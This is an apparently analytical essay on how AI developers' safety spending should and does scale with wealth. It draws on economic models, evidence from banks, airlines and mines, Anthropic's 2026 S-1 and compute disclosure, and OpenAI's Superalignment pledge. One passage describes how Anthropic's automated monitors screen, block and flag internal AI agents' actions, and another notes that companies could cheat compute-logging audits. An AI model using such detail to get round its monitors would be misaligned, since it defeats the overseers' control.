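In Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion.

The most concrete figure to compare with these is Ord's 2020 estimate of $100 million a year in spending on existential risks of all kinds. The lower end of Jones's recommendation, $310 billion, is about 3,100 times as much. The forum post's title refers to a similar gap of three OOMs (orders of magnitude), or a factor of a thousand. Spending on AI safety may have grown a great deal since Ord's estimate, but even $10 billion a year would be only about 3 percent of the $310 billion.

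Current spending on AI safety is hard to total because much of the work happens inside AI companies and, as Gan points out, safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. Counting ordinary product testing as safety work would narrow the gap between current spending and the recommended share.

Societies also spend little on other extinction risks. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates that American planetary defence cost about $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If a life is valued at $0.75 million, the optimal spending on AI safety under his equation is zero in the baseline.

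Chevalier finds the core of Jones's case for much more spending "incontrovertible" and does not conclude that $0.75 million is the correct value. She suggests several reasons why actual budgets are low. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may struggle to judge small probabilities. Countries can also leave the cost to others, and nearly all of the world's asteroid defence spending comes from the United States and Europe.

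Chevalier expects these problems to be worse for AI, where the probability of disaster is more subjective and countries can profit by ignoring the risk. Asteroid defence also has a clearer technical solution, since NASA deflected an asteroid in a 2022 test. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

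## What the prediction becomes for a company

In the growth models, the safety share rises because people who already consume a great deal gain little from consuming more. A company pays its profits to its owners or reinvests them rather than consuming them. Owners who hold shares in many companies gain about as much from an extra billion dollars whether this company earned one billion that year or fifty, so a manager who maximizes profit for them values an extra dollar equally at any level of profit.

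The company has a γ of zero. In Hall and Jones's model, the share of spending that goes to health rises because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to a year's consumption. For the company, the equivalent ratio is its loss in a disaster divided by its total value. If the disaster destroys the whole company, that ratio is one, however rich the company becomes.

### A firm that could lose everything

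An invented example shows what this does to safety spending. A firm worth V spends S on safety, and a disaster then destroys the firm with probability aS^(−b). The constant a sets the level of danger, and b is the percentage by which the probability falls when S rises by 1 percent. Another dollar of safety is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar, so the best amount is

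S = (abV)^(1/(1+b))

With b = 1, safety spending grows with the square root of V. A firm 100 times as valuable spends 10 times as much on safety, so the share of its value that it spends on safety is a tenth as large. The wealth elasticity of safety spending is 1/(1+b), which is below one for every positive b.

An AI developer's danger may grow with its value, because more capable models are worth more and can do more harm. If danger, a, grows in proportion to value, V, the share of value spent on safety stays constant when b = 1 and rises only when b is below one, meaning that safety responds weakly to spending. The table starts with a firm worth $10 billion that spends $100 million on safety. Each cell shows the best safety spending as a share of the firm's value, with the remaining chance of disaster in brackets.

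| b | Worth $10 billion | Worth $1 trillion, same danger | Worth $1 trillion, 100 times the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% (2%) | 0.22% (0.43%) | 4.6% (9.3%) |
| 1 | 1% (1%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 1% (1%) |
| 2 | 1% (0.5%) | 0.05% (0.02%) | 0.22% (0.11%) |

In every cell the share equals b times the remaining chance of disaster. This is close to Jones's rule for a planner, with the value of life removed. For a given b, the firm therefore raises its share only when its remaining risk rises. A planner with a high γ can raise the share while the risk falls, as happens on the downward slope of the Kuznets curve.

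Here too, whether the share spent on safety rises can depend on whether it is measured against revenue or valuation. If investors quadruple the firm's valuation while its revenue and the danger stay the same, the firm doubles its safety spending at b = 1. That spending then doubles as a share of revenue but halves as a share of valuation. The firm also ignores harm to everyone else, so even a rising share may be too small for society.

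Wealth might still raise the share spent on safety in ways the example leaves out. A rich firm may have more to lose relative to its current business, or it may no longer be short of cash. Courts can take more from it, and the people who run it may be rich enough to care less about further profit. Studies of banks, airlines and mines give some idea of how strong these effects are.

### Banks with more to lose

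Where the state insures bank deposits, a bank's owners keep the gains from risky lending while the insurer bears part of the losses. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes one restraint on the owners' risk-taking, franchise value, which is the present value of the profits a bank can expect if it stays in business. The owners lose those profits if the bank fails.

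*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used this idea to explain why American banks had so much trouble in the 1980s. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of owning a bank, so banks held less capital and riskier assets. He found the expected link between falling value and rising risk. His 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. *Banks with something to lose* found that from 1986 to 1994, too, banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their portfolios.

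These results look more favorable to a rising share than the invented firm does, because regulators judge a bank's capital relative to its assets. But researchers usually measure franchise value relative to a bank's size too, so they are comparing banks by how large their future profits are relative to today's business. A bank that doubled in every respect would have the same franchise value by this measure. The AI developer most like a bank with high franchise value is a young one whose valuation is many times its revenue. It has a strong reason to protect its future, but that reason weakens relative to its revenue as revenue catches up with the valuation.

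Having more to lose doesn't always make a bank safer. In *Does skin in the game help?*, Pathan, Haq and Williams (2016) found a convex relation between franchise value and risk at large American bank holding companies, which means that a protective effect weakens as franchise value rises and can eventually reverse. Banks may also take risks to gain franchise value. An AI developer has a similar reason to hurry, since falling behind its rivals could destroy much of its value even without an accident.

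### Airlines, factories and the cost of being poor

A firm short of cash may cut safety first, because the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect in the accident records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience and the general improvement in air safety. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents.

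That estimate is imprecise, and the usual margin of error just includes zero. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines had more accidents than usual after unprofitable years, so the pattern isn't just due to some airlines having managers who are better at both profit and safety.

The effect was concentrated among smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. The accident data are too sparse to prove that the groups differ, but the contrast is sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where higher margins were associated with fewer reports at small and medium airlines and more at large ones. Some of that contrast could reflect how willingly airlines report their own incidents.

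Cohn and Wardlaw (*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, 2016) studied injuries at American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. They used three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Their estimates imply that a typical (one standard deviation) rise in cash flow lowers a firm's injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent, with larger effects at firms with more debt. The effect had the same direction in all three unrelated events, which is good evidence that money itself affects safety.

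But Cohn and Wardlaw also found a link between more cash and fewer injuries only when they compared different firms. The link disappeared when they followed the same workplace over time. Together with Rose's results, this suggests that extra money improves safety most at firms that are short of it. A developer that can barely pay its staff may neglect safety and then catch up after a funding round. Once it can pay for every safety project it considers worthwhile, this effect gives it no reason to keep raising the share it spends on safety.

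Madsen, of Brigham Young University, found a less regular pattern in a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, and accidents were 7 percent less likely for each 10 percent that profits deviated from it. If managers skimp on safety mainly when a financial goal is just within reach, growing richer will do little to make a company safer, because targets usually rise with profits.

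### Safety during a boom

AI developers' situation is more like a mining boom than a bank's steady profits. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used changes in world metal prices to study safety at American mines from 1983 to 2015. AMSJ's *Mining safety research provides a link between demand and safety performance* describes two effects of higher prices in their data. Higher prices give a mine money to replace worn-out equipment, but they also make it more expensive to train workers or slow production, because the lost output is worth more.

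The second force was stronger. When the price of a mineral rose by 1 percent, serious injuries and deaths rose by 0.15 percent and safety violations by 0.13 percent, according to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*. When only a mine's cash flow rose, injuries fell, which agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's results. The findings also show that a boom can make a company both richer and less safe.

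Suppose the firm in the invented example becomes 100 times as valuable, and each unit of safety work becomes 100 times as expensive because the staff and chips could earn that much more elsewhere. If the danger stays the same, the firm buys the same amount of safety work as before at 100 times the price. Its safety spending remains a constant share of its value, but the firm is no safer.

Mining injuries are common enough for companies to learn from and mostly harm the company's own workers, whereas AI catastrophes would be rare and would mostly harm outsiders. Both differences give an AI developer less reason than a mining company to protect safety during a boom.

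### Liability and personal fortunes

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, a company worth $10 billion has reason to ignore nine tenths of it, while a company worth $1 trillion has reason to consider all of it. Growing richer therefore strengthens the threat of being sued, but only until the company could pay in full. In the example with b = 1, a company that faces only this liability spends 3.2 times as much on safety when its value rises 100-fold, so the share of its value spent on safety falls to about a thirtieth of what it was. Liability gives a company no incentive, at any level of wealth, to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no courts.

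Companies respond when accidents become more costly to them. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state had raised the expected cost of future accidents. In the second year after the disaster, productivity at these mines was 11 percent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower. Using standard values for lives and injuries, the lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety. Because the mines had not become richer, the study is evidence that penalties affect safety but provides little evidence about the effect of wealth.

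The original argument applies most directly to the people who run a company. A founder with a γ above one finds it easier to give up a given percentage of consumption as their fortune grows. If the founder controls the company, the share it spends on safety could rise for the reason the growth models give. Wealthy employees could press for this too, or donate their stock to safety work outside the company.

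How much this matters depends on who makes the decisions. *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) argues that managers who dislike risk can partly offset the owners' appetite for it. A manager whose career and savings depend on one bank has more to lose if it fails than a shareholder with many investments. As a company sells shares to outsiders, the outsiders' preferences may count for more. Pathan and colleagues also found that bank risk has a convex relation with the chief executive's shareholding, so a larger personal stake doesn't reliably produce caution.

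A founder may also want money for something other than consumption. Another $10 billion might not change the founder's daily life, but it might pay for a data center that determines which company leads the industry. If the founder cares mainly about winning, or believes that the company's success will benefit the world, the value of extra money may hardly fall as the founder gets richer. None of the bank studies can establish how much it falls for AI developers, and a rising share of spending on safety depends most on this.

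### How Gan divides a laboratory's compute

Gan finds that safety research should shrink relative to customer use as a developer's compute grows. In his model, a regulator divides that compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting the loss of services to customers and the delay to new capabilities.

Each use of compute has diminishing returns. Halving the share of compute used for capability research slows progress by about 30 percent. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the developer learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share used for safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The value customers get also grows with the square root of the service they receive.

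A company has to take compute for safety from either serving customers or capability research. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when the research is finished. At a safety share of about 15 percent, moving one more percentage point from research to safety delays the end of the research by roughly three days. The resulting reduction in total hazard is 25 percent larger than if the point came from customers.

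Gan nonetheless finds that a company should take the compute from research only if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all compute once research ends. If customers could use nearly all of it, the compute should come from their share instead. The answer also changes if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, as Anthropic's appears to, based on its 2026 accounts.

The timing result comes from the regulator's choice between safety and customers. At the best division, the last unit of compute is worth the same in both uses. With the square roots above, this gives

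safety compute / customer compute ∝ (danger still ahead / value of serving customers)²

The value of serving customers here means the value of giving them a fixed share of compute. It grows because total compute grows and better models make each chip more useful. The remaining danger shrinks over the period, so new safety knowledge has less to prevent. Both changes push the ratio down.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. That growth alone, less a small discount for time, lowers the ratio by about 10.5 percent a month. Safety research can still receive more compute in absolute terms. If customers keep a constant share, total compute grows by about 12 percent a month and safety compute grows by 0.5 percent, before the other two forces reduce it.

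Gan also calculated schedules that leave capability research at 50 percent. The best one he found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers that share until it reaches the permitted minimum of 5 percent, halfway through the growth in capability. This schedule brings the chance of catastrophe down to 51 percent. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent is an equal loss to customers and leaves the chance at 58 percent.

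The developer in this model carries out the regulator's plan and has no aims of its own, so Gan's result doesn't predict what a profit-maximizing company would do.

### Where Gan and the growth models part ways

Gan attributes the opposite result to three assumptions, one of which is that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. If the part of learning that needs compute instead grew with the square root of the amount, growth would raise the value of safety research and customer service equally, so the ratio would not depend on growth.

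He also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable model is finished. If some danger continued, safety knowledge would remain useful for longer and the ratio would fall more slowly, but it would still fall if the other assumptions held.

The remaining assumption is that the regulator weights a unit of service equally at every date, even though customers receive far more service later. In the growth models, abundance makes extra consumption less valuable. Gan's square root allows for some of this but corresponds to a γ of only 0.5, and at that value the planner in most of the growth models would not raise the safety share either. Much of the disagreement is therefore again about the value of γ.

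Gan works out how the ratio changes when extra service loses value faster. The table applies his formula to the effect of growing compute and discounting. The calculation holds the customers' share of compute constant and leaves out changes in danger and model quality.

| γ for customer services | Monthly change in safety compute relative to customer compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (Gan's baseline) | −10.5% |
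| 1 | +0.5% |
| 1.5 | +12.8% |
| 2 | +26.6% |

At γ = 1.5, growing abundance now raises the ratio. The shrinking danger lowers it by only about 1 percent a month at the start of Gan's scenario, because most of the danger comes late. Near the end, this effect far outweighs that of abundance, because almost no danger is left to prevent. A regulator who valued services this way would probably raise safety relative to customer use at first and lower it later. If the extra safety compute came from customers, their shrinking share would slow the rise.

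Evidence on the value of γ is limited. Gan cites estimates that demand for language-model output rises by slightly more than 1 percent when its price falls by 1 percent. Under his pricing assumptions, this puts γ just below one, where growing compute hardly affects the ratio. These estimates cover the short run. Over several years, customers may find many more uses for cheaper output, which would imply a lower γ.

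Safety research could also become more productive as models improve, for instance if they take over much of the work. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month to reverse the fall in his baseline. A threefold increase over the 18 months would not be enough.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each account predicts a different pattern in a developer's figures.

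| Account | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| The people in charge care less about extra profit as they grow richer | Safety spending grows faster than revenue and company value, even when the danger has not changed |
| A profit-maximizing company has more to lose | Safety spending grows more slowly than company value unless the danger grows too |
| The company was short of cash | The safety share jumps after a funding round and then levels off, mostly at poorer developers |
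| A boom makes safety work more expensive | Safety work falls behind and incidents increase when demand for compute is strongest |
| The company follows Gan's plan | Safety starts with a large share of compute and then falls relative to customer use |

A falling share of compute for safety is consistent with both Gan's plan and profit maximization, but the two start from different levels. Gan's best schedule devotes more than a third of compute to safety before reducing it, so a developer whose share falls from 5 percent to 3 percent can't claim to have done the safety work early.

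A rising share is harder to interpret because AI developers' wealth and the danger from their models have grown together. The most useful cases are those in which only one changes. If a developer's valuation doubles because investors are more enthusiastic, and its AI models are no more dangerous than before, the growth models and the example of a firm with more to lose both predict that safety spending will rise as a share of revenue. Only the growth models predict that it will also rise as a share of the company's value. If the safety share instead rises after an alarming test result, while the company's finances stay the same, the cause is probably danger rather than wealth.

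When pay and chip prices are rising, staff hours and compute are better measures than dollars, because dollar spending can grow without any additional work. Neither measures whether the work is effective. To test his predictions, Gan wants figures on how much particular safety work reduces the assessed danger, as well as on research compute, customer use, idle capacity and capability progress. Companies rarely keep such records. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety, even though the activities are far easier to identify there than in AI research.

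## What Anthropic's published figures show

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough figures for a partial test. In September 2026 it disclosed what share of its research computing went to safety in one week. In October it published its accounts in preparation for selling shares to the public. Together, these disclosures give a rough figure for its safety compute in 2026. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for 2025, but we can work out how small it must have been if safety compute has kept pace with the company's wealth.

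### One week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, proposes three things that AI developers could measure and publish: how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic found that about 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. R&D compute excludes the compute used to serve customers.

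Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. Alignment is the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or behavior.

Some research, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and called its figures conservative for that reason, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If a twentieth of the compute labelled as capability advanced both equally, and half of that were counted as safety instead, the safety figure would rise from 6 percent to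 a little over 8 percent. Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

News reports differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today all describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. The first reading is more likely because it fits Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which says that safety received 6 to 12 percent of compute depending on the type of research. If that reading is right, AI-driven research used at most half of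 Anthropic's R&D compute that week, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that all safety work received.

Anthropic said it would publish these measurements regularly. EconoTimes was still reporting the figure for the July week on 25 October, and no later figure appears to be public. One week is weak evidence of a trend, since a large training run or a round of tests before a release could easily change the share.

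### The accounts

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus that companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States. On 2 November it amended the filing to add results through September. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the first version to compare the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

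| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Compute for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| R&D and internal compute, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

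Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how much goes to research and how much to customers. Tom's Hardware therefore estimated the last row by subtracting from the total the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access could have cost. The result is a minimum, although it includes employees' everyday use of Claude, some of which isn't research. Gan estimates that at least 73 percent of the compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, including free access.

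Anthropic's valuation grew slightly faster than its revenue. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts the valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026.

Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. The sale price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including those that employees and others had a right to receive (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, then fell to around $99 (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

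### The break-even share for 2025

Anthropic's estimated safety compute for the first half of 2026 is about $356 million (six percent of $5.93 billion), which equals 2.2 percent of revenue and 4.0 percent of all compute. At that rate, the full-year total would be about $710 million. This is roughly seven times Ord's 2020 estimate of worldwide spending aimed specifically at existential risk, and about 0.2 percent of the $310 billion a year at the lower end of Jones's recommendation for the United States.

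Revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years. If safety compute grew by the same factor, it was about $25 million in the first half of 2025, or 2.1 percent of R&D compute at the time. Safety compute has since risen as a share of revenue if its actual share of R&D compute then was below 2.1 percent, and fallen if it was above.

The same calculation works for any total:

break-even share in 2025 = 6% × growth in R&D compute / growth in the chosen total

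This is 2.1 percent for revenue (6% × 4.94 / 14.04) and 7.7 percent for all compute (6% × 4.94 / 3.84). The next table shows what several possible shares for 2025 would mean. The last column gives the wealth elasticity of safety compute, with revenue as the measure of wealth. I calculated it from logarithms because the changes are large.

| Assumed safety share of R&D compute, first half of 2025 | Safety compute | Share of revenue (2.2% in 2026) | Share of all compute (4.0% in 2026) | Elasticity |
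|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12 million | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| 2.1% | $25 million | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| 4% | $48 million | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.8 |
| 6% | $72 million | 6.2% | 3.1% | 0.6 |
| 7.7% | $92 million | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| 12% | $144 million | 12.4% | 6.2% | 0.3 |

If the 2025 share was between 2.1 and 7.7 percent, safety compute rose as a share of all compute but fell as a share of revenue. Anthropic and a critic could then use accurate figures to support opposite conclusions about whether safety was keeping pace with the company's growth.

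Anthropic would have had to almost triple safety's share of R&D compute in about a year for safety spending to have risen as a share of revenue. That seems unlikely. The first large investment the company received, in 2021, paid for research into reliable and steerable AI, so safety was presumably already more than a token part of its research in 2025.

However, AI agents might have caused such an increase. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26 percent by August, according to Business Today. If AI-driven research used 40 percent of R&D compute in the July week, and 12 percent of that went to safety, then only 2 percent of the remaining R&D compute went to safety. If Anthropic had also devoted 2 percent of its R&D compute to safety in early 2025, when agents did little of the work, safety spending would have just kept pace with revenue. But if AI-driven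 research used 20 percent of R&D compute in the July week, safety's share of the rest would be 4.5 percent, well above the break-even share.

### How much the assumptions matter

The calculation treats the July week as typical of the preceding six months. The break-even share for revenue drops to 1.1 percent if safety's true share over those months was 3 percent, and rises to 4.2 percent if safety's share was 12 percent.

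Errors in the estimate of R&D compute matter much less, because the formula uses only its growth. If free access had cost nothing in either year, the break-even share would still be 2.1 percent. If it had cost nothing in one year and the maximum in the other, the break-even share would be between 1.9 and 2.3 percent. Everyday internal use would bias the result only if it grew faster or slower than research.

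Another assumption is that 6 percent of computing capacity costs 6 percent of the money. This would overstate safety spending if safety researchers tended to use older, cheaper chips. The test also works only if research is labeled the same way in both years. If more of Anthropic's research now serves safety and capability equally, counting all such work as capability would understate the growth in safety research.

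Revenue grew much faster than compute spending until June 2026, but the accounts for July to September complicate that trend. Revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If safety had kept a constant share of compute spending over that period, its share of revenue would have fallen by about four fifths.

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72. Compute spending rose by 78 percent in three months, while revenue rose by 47 percent, according to Sacra's figures. If safety work had kept a constant share of compute spending, its share of revenue would have risen by about a fifth. But part of the increase in compute spending came from higher prices. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term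 computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Safety spending could therefore have grown faster than revenue without a matching increase in safety work.

### Staff, monitoring and lost sales

Anthropic may spend about as much on people as on compute for safety research. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*). If a tenth of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year (both figures are invented), they would cost $265 million per half-year.

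Counting staff costs probably makes it less likely that safety spending has kept pace with revenue. Headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, while revenue over the preceding 12 months grew by about 1,200 percent. For the number of safety staff to have grown as fast as revenue, their share of all employees would have had to rise almost fivefold, for instance from 10 to 48 percent. Spending on safety staff could have grown faster than their number if pay rose steeply.

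Monitoring is the category most likely to have grown faster than revenue. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened each action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged one or two in a thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. This screening uses compute, and much of it must be new, since agents did far less of the research a year earlier. It's unclear whether Anthropic's 6 percent includes this screening.

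Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every computing job by type, so that outsiders can check how much computing goes to capability research. Their example log lists a program that detects misuse as monitoring, separately from R&D. If Anthropic separates monitoring from R&D in the same way, the 6 percent excludes the safeguards that protect its products.

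Dean and Larsen also argue that a basic log would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire estimated safety compute, so auditing that could verify a large cut in capability research might still miss changes in safety research.

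Spending to protect models from theft may also not appear in R&D compute, and sales that a company gives up for safety don't appear in its accounts as an expense. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Refusing all of that business would have cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, two to three times the cost of safety compute over the same months if safety used 4 percent of all compute. Some of these violations have nothing to do with safety, and the estimate covers revenue that Anthropic received, so it excludes business the company turned away. Any dangerous business it refused would still count as safety spending as the growth models define it, as would output lost to training pauses.

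### Revenue, valuation or spending

The choice of total largely determines whether safety appears to have kept pace. The next table applies the break-even formula to five totals.

| Total | Growth | Safety's share rose if its 2025 share of R&D compute was below |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation (March 2025 to May 2026) | 15.7-fold | 1.9% |
| Revenue | 14-fold | 2.1% |
| R&D compute | 4.9-fold | 6% |
| All compute | 3.8-fold | 7.7% |
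| Compute for paying customers | 2.3-fold | 12.7% |

Revenue growth exaggerates how much richer Anthropic became, although revenue looks like the natural equivalent of a society's output. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $2.5 billion and an operating loss of $5.2 billion, so it spent about $7.8 billion, most of it covered by investors. In the same months of 2026 it spent $34.5 billion. Operating expenses grew 4.4-fold while revenue grew 13-fold. If safety had kept a constant share of R&D compute between the two half-years, safety compute would have grown 4.9-fold, roughly keeping pace with total spending, but its share of revenue would have fallen by almost two thirds.

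Operating expenses are probably the best measure of the resources the company has to divide, since they include spending funded by investors. But the growth models' prediction depends on how little an extra dollar matters to the people who divide those resources, which operating expenses don't measure.

Valuation is a better guide to the founders' personal wealth, because their fortunes consist largely of Anthropic shares. The seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. They also control 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot force the company to maximize profit. If leaders' personal wealth can raise a company's safety share, Anthropic is one of the likelier companies to show it. Valuation is also the right measure for testing the theory that a company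 grows more careful when it has more to lose.

Valuation is hard to use because it changes much faster than any safety budget could. Using February's valuation instead of May's raises the break-even share from 1.9 to 4.8 percent. On the first day of trading, the share price opened a third above the offering price, although the danger from Anthropic's models had not changed. An average over a year or more would be more informative than any single valuation.

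Profit would be an even worse measure of wealth. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. The notes gained value because the company did, so Anthropic's growing wealth appeared in its accounts as a loss.

A lack of cash seems to hold safety back at poorer firms, but Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost as much as it had raised from investors in total. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

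Anthropic was limited more by computing capacity than by money. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had available, so chips used for safety research could have been earning revenue. Each dollar spent on compute for paying customers brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. At the later rate, the $356 million of safety compute could have earned about $2.4 billion, though extra capacity might have sold for less than the average. Similarly, high prices during the mining boom made it more expensive to stop production for safety. A company in this position could give up far more sales for safety than before while its recorded safety spending fell as a share of revenue.

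Comparing safety compute with R&D compute or with compute for paying customers measures priorities more than wealth. If the danger comes mainly from capability research, safety's share of R&D compute is the most relevant to risk, because it compares the work that reduces the danger with the work that creates it. The comparison with customer compute is the relevant one for Gan's plan, in which safety starts large and then shrinks relative to customer use. Anthropic would fit that pattern only if safety had more than 12.7 percent of R&D compute in early 2025.

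Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a promise that resembles the growth models' prediction. When Anthropic's stock began trading, he said the company's talent would have to go toward checking that its systems are safe "even more so than it has already", and that its stronger finances strengthened its resolve (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The newsletter thezvi, however, interpreted the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Neither the promise nor the prospectus, which has to appeal to investors, is strong evidence of what Anthropic will spend. If Anthropic repeats its measurement in July 2027 with the same labels, outsiders will be able to compare two measured shares without guessing the earlier one.

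## What other developers' pledges, research and delays show

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, gave a figure for its safety compute three years before Anthropic did, but the figure was a promise rather than a measurement. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

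### A promise that shrinks as the company grows

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured "to date", which is a fixed amount. If its capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2 percent of the total.

OpenAI grew that much in about two years. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualized revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or 2.1 percent of the 2025 capacity. A company that did only what OpenAI promised would have a wealth elasticity of safety spending of zero.

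The promise was also vague about timing. A person familiar with the team said in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table shows safety's share of each year's compute under these readings if compute triples every year, roughly OpenAI's pace from 2023 to 2025.

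| Safety compute, as a percentage of the 2023 amount | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The team seems to have received very little compute. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that its compute never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 or 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips are usually cheaper, so the team's share of spending may have been even smaller than its share of compute.

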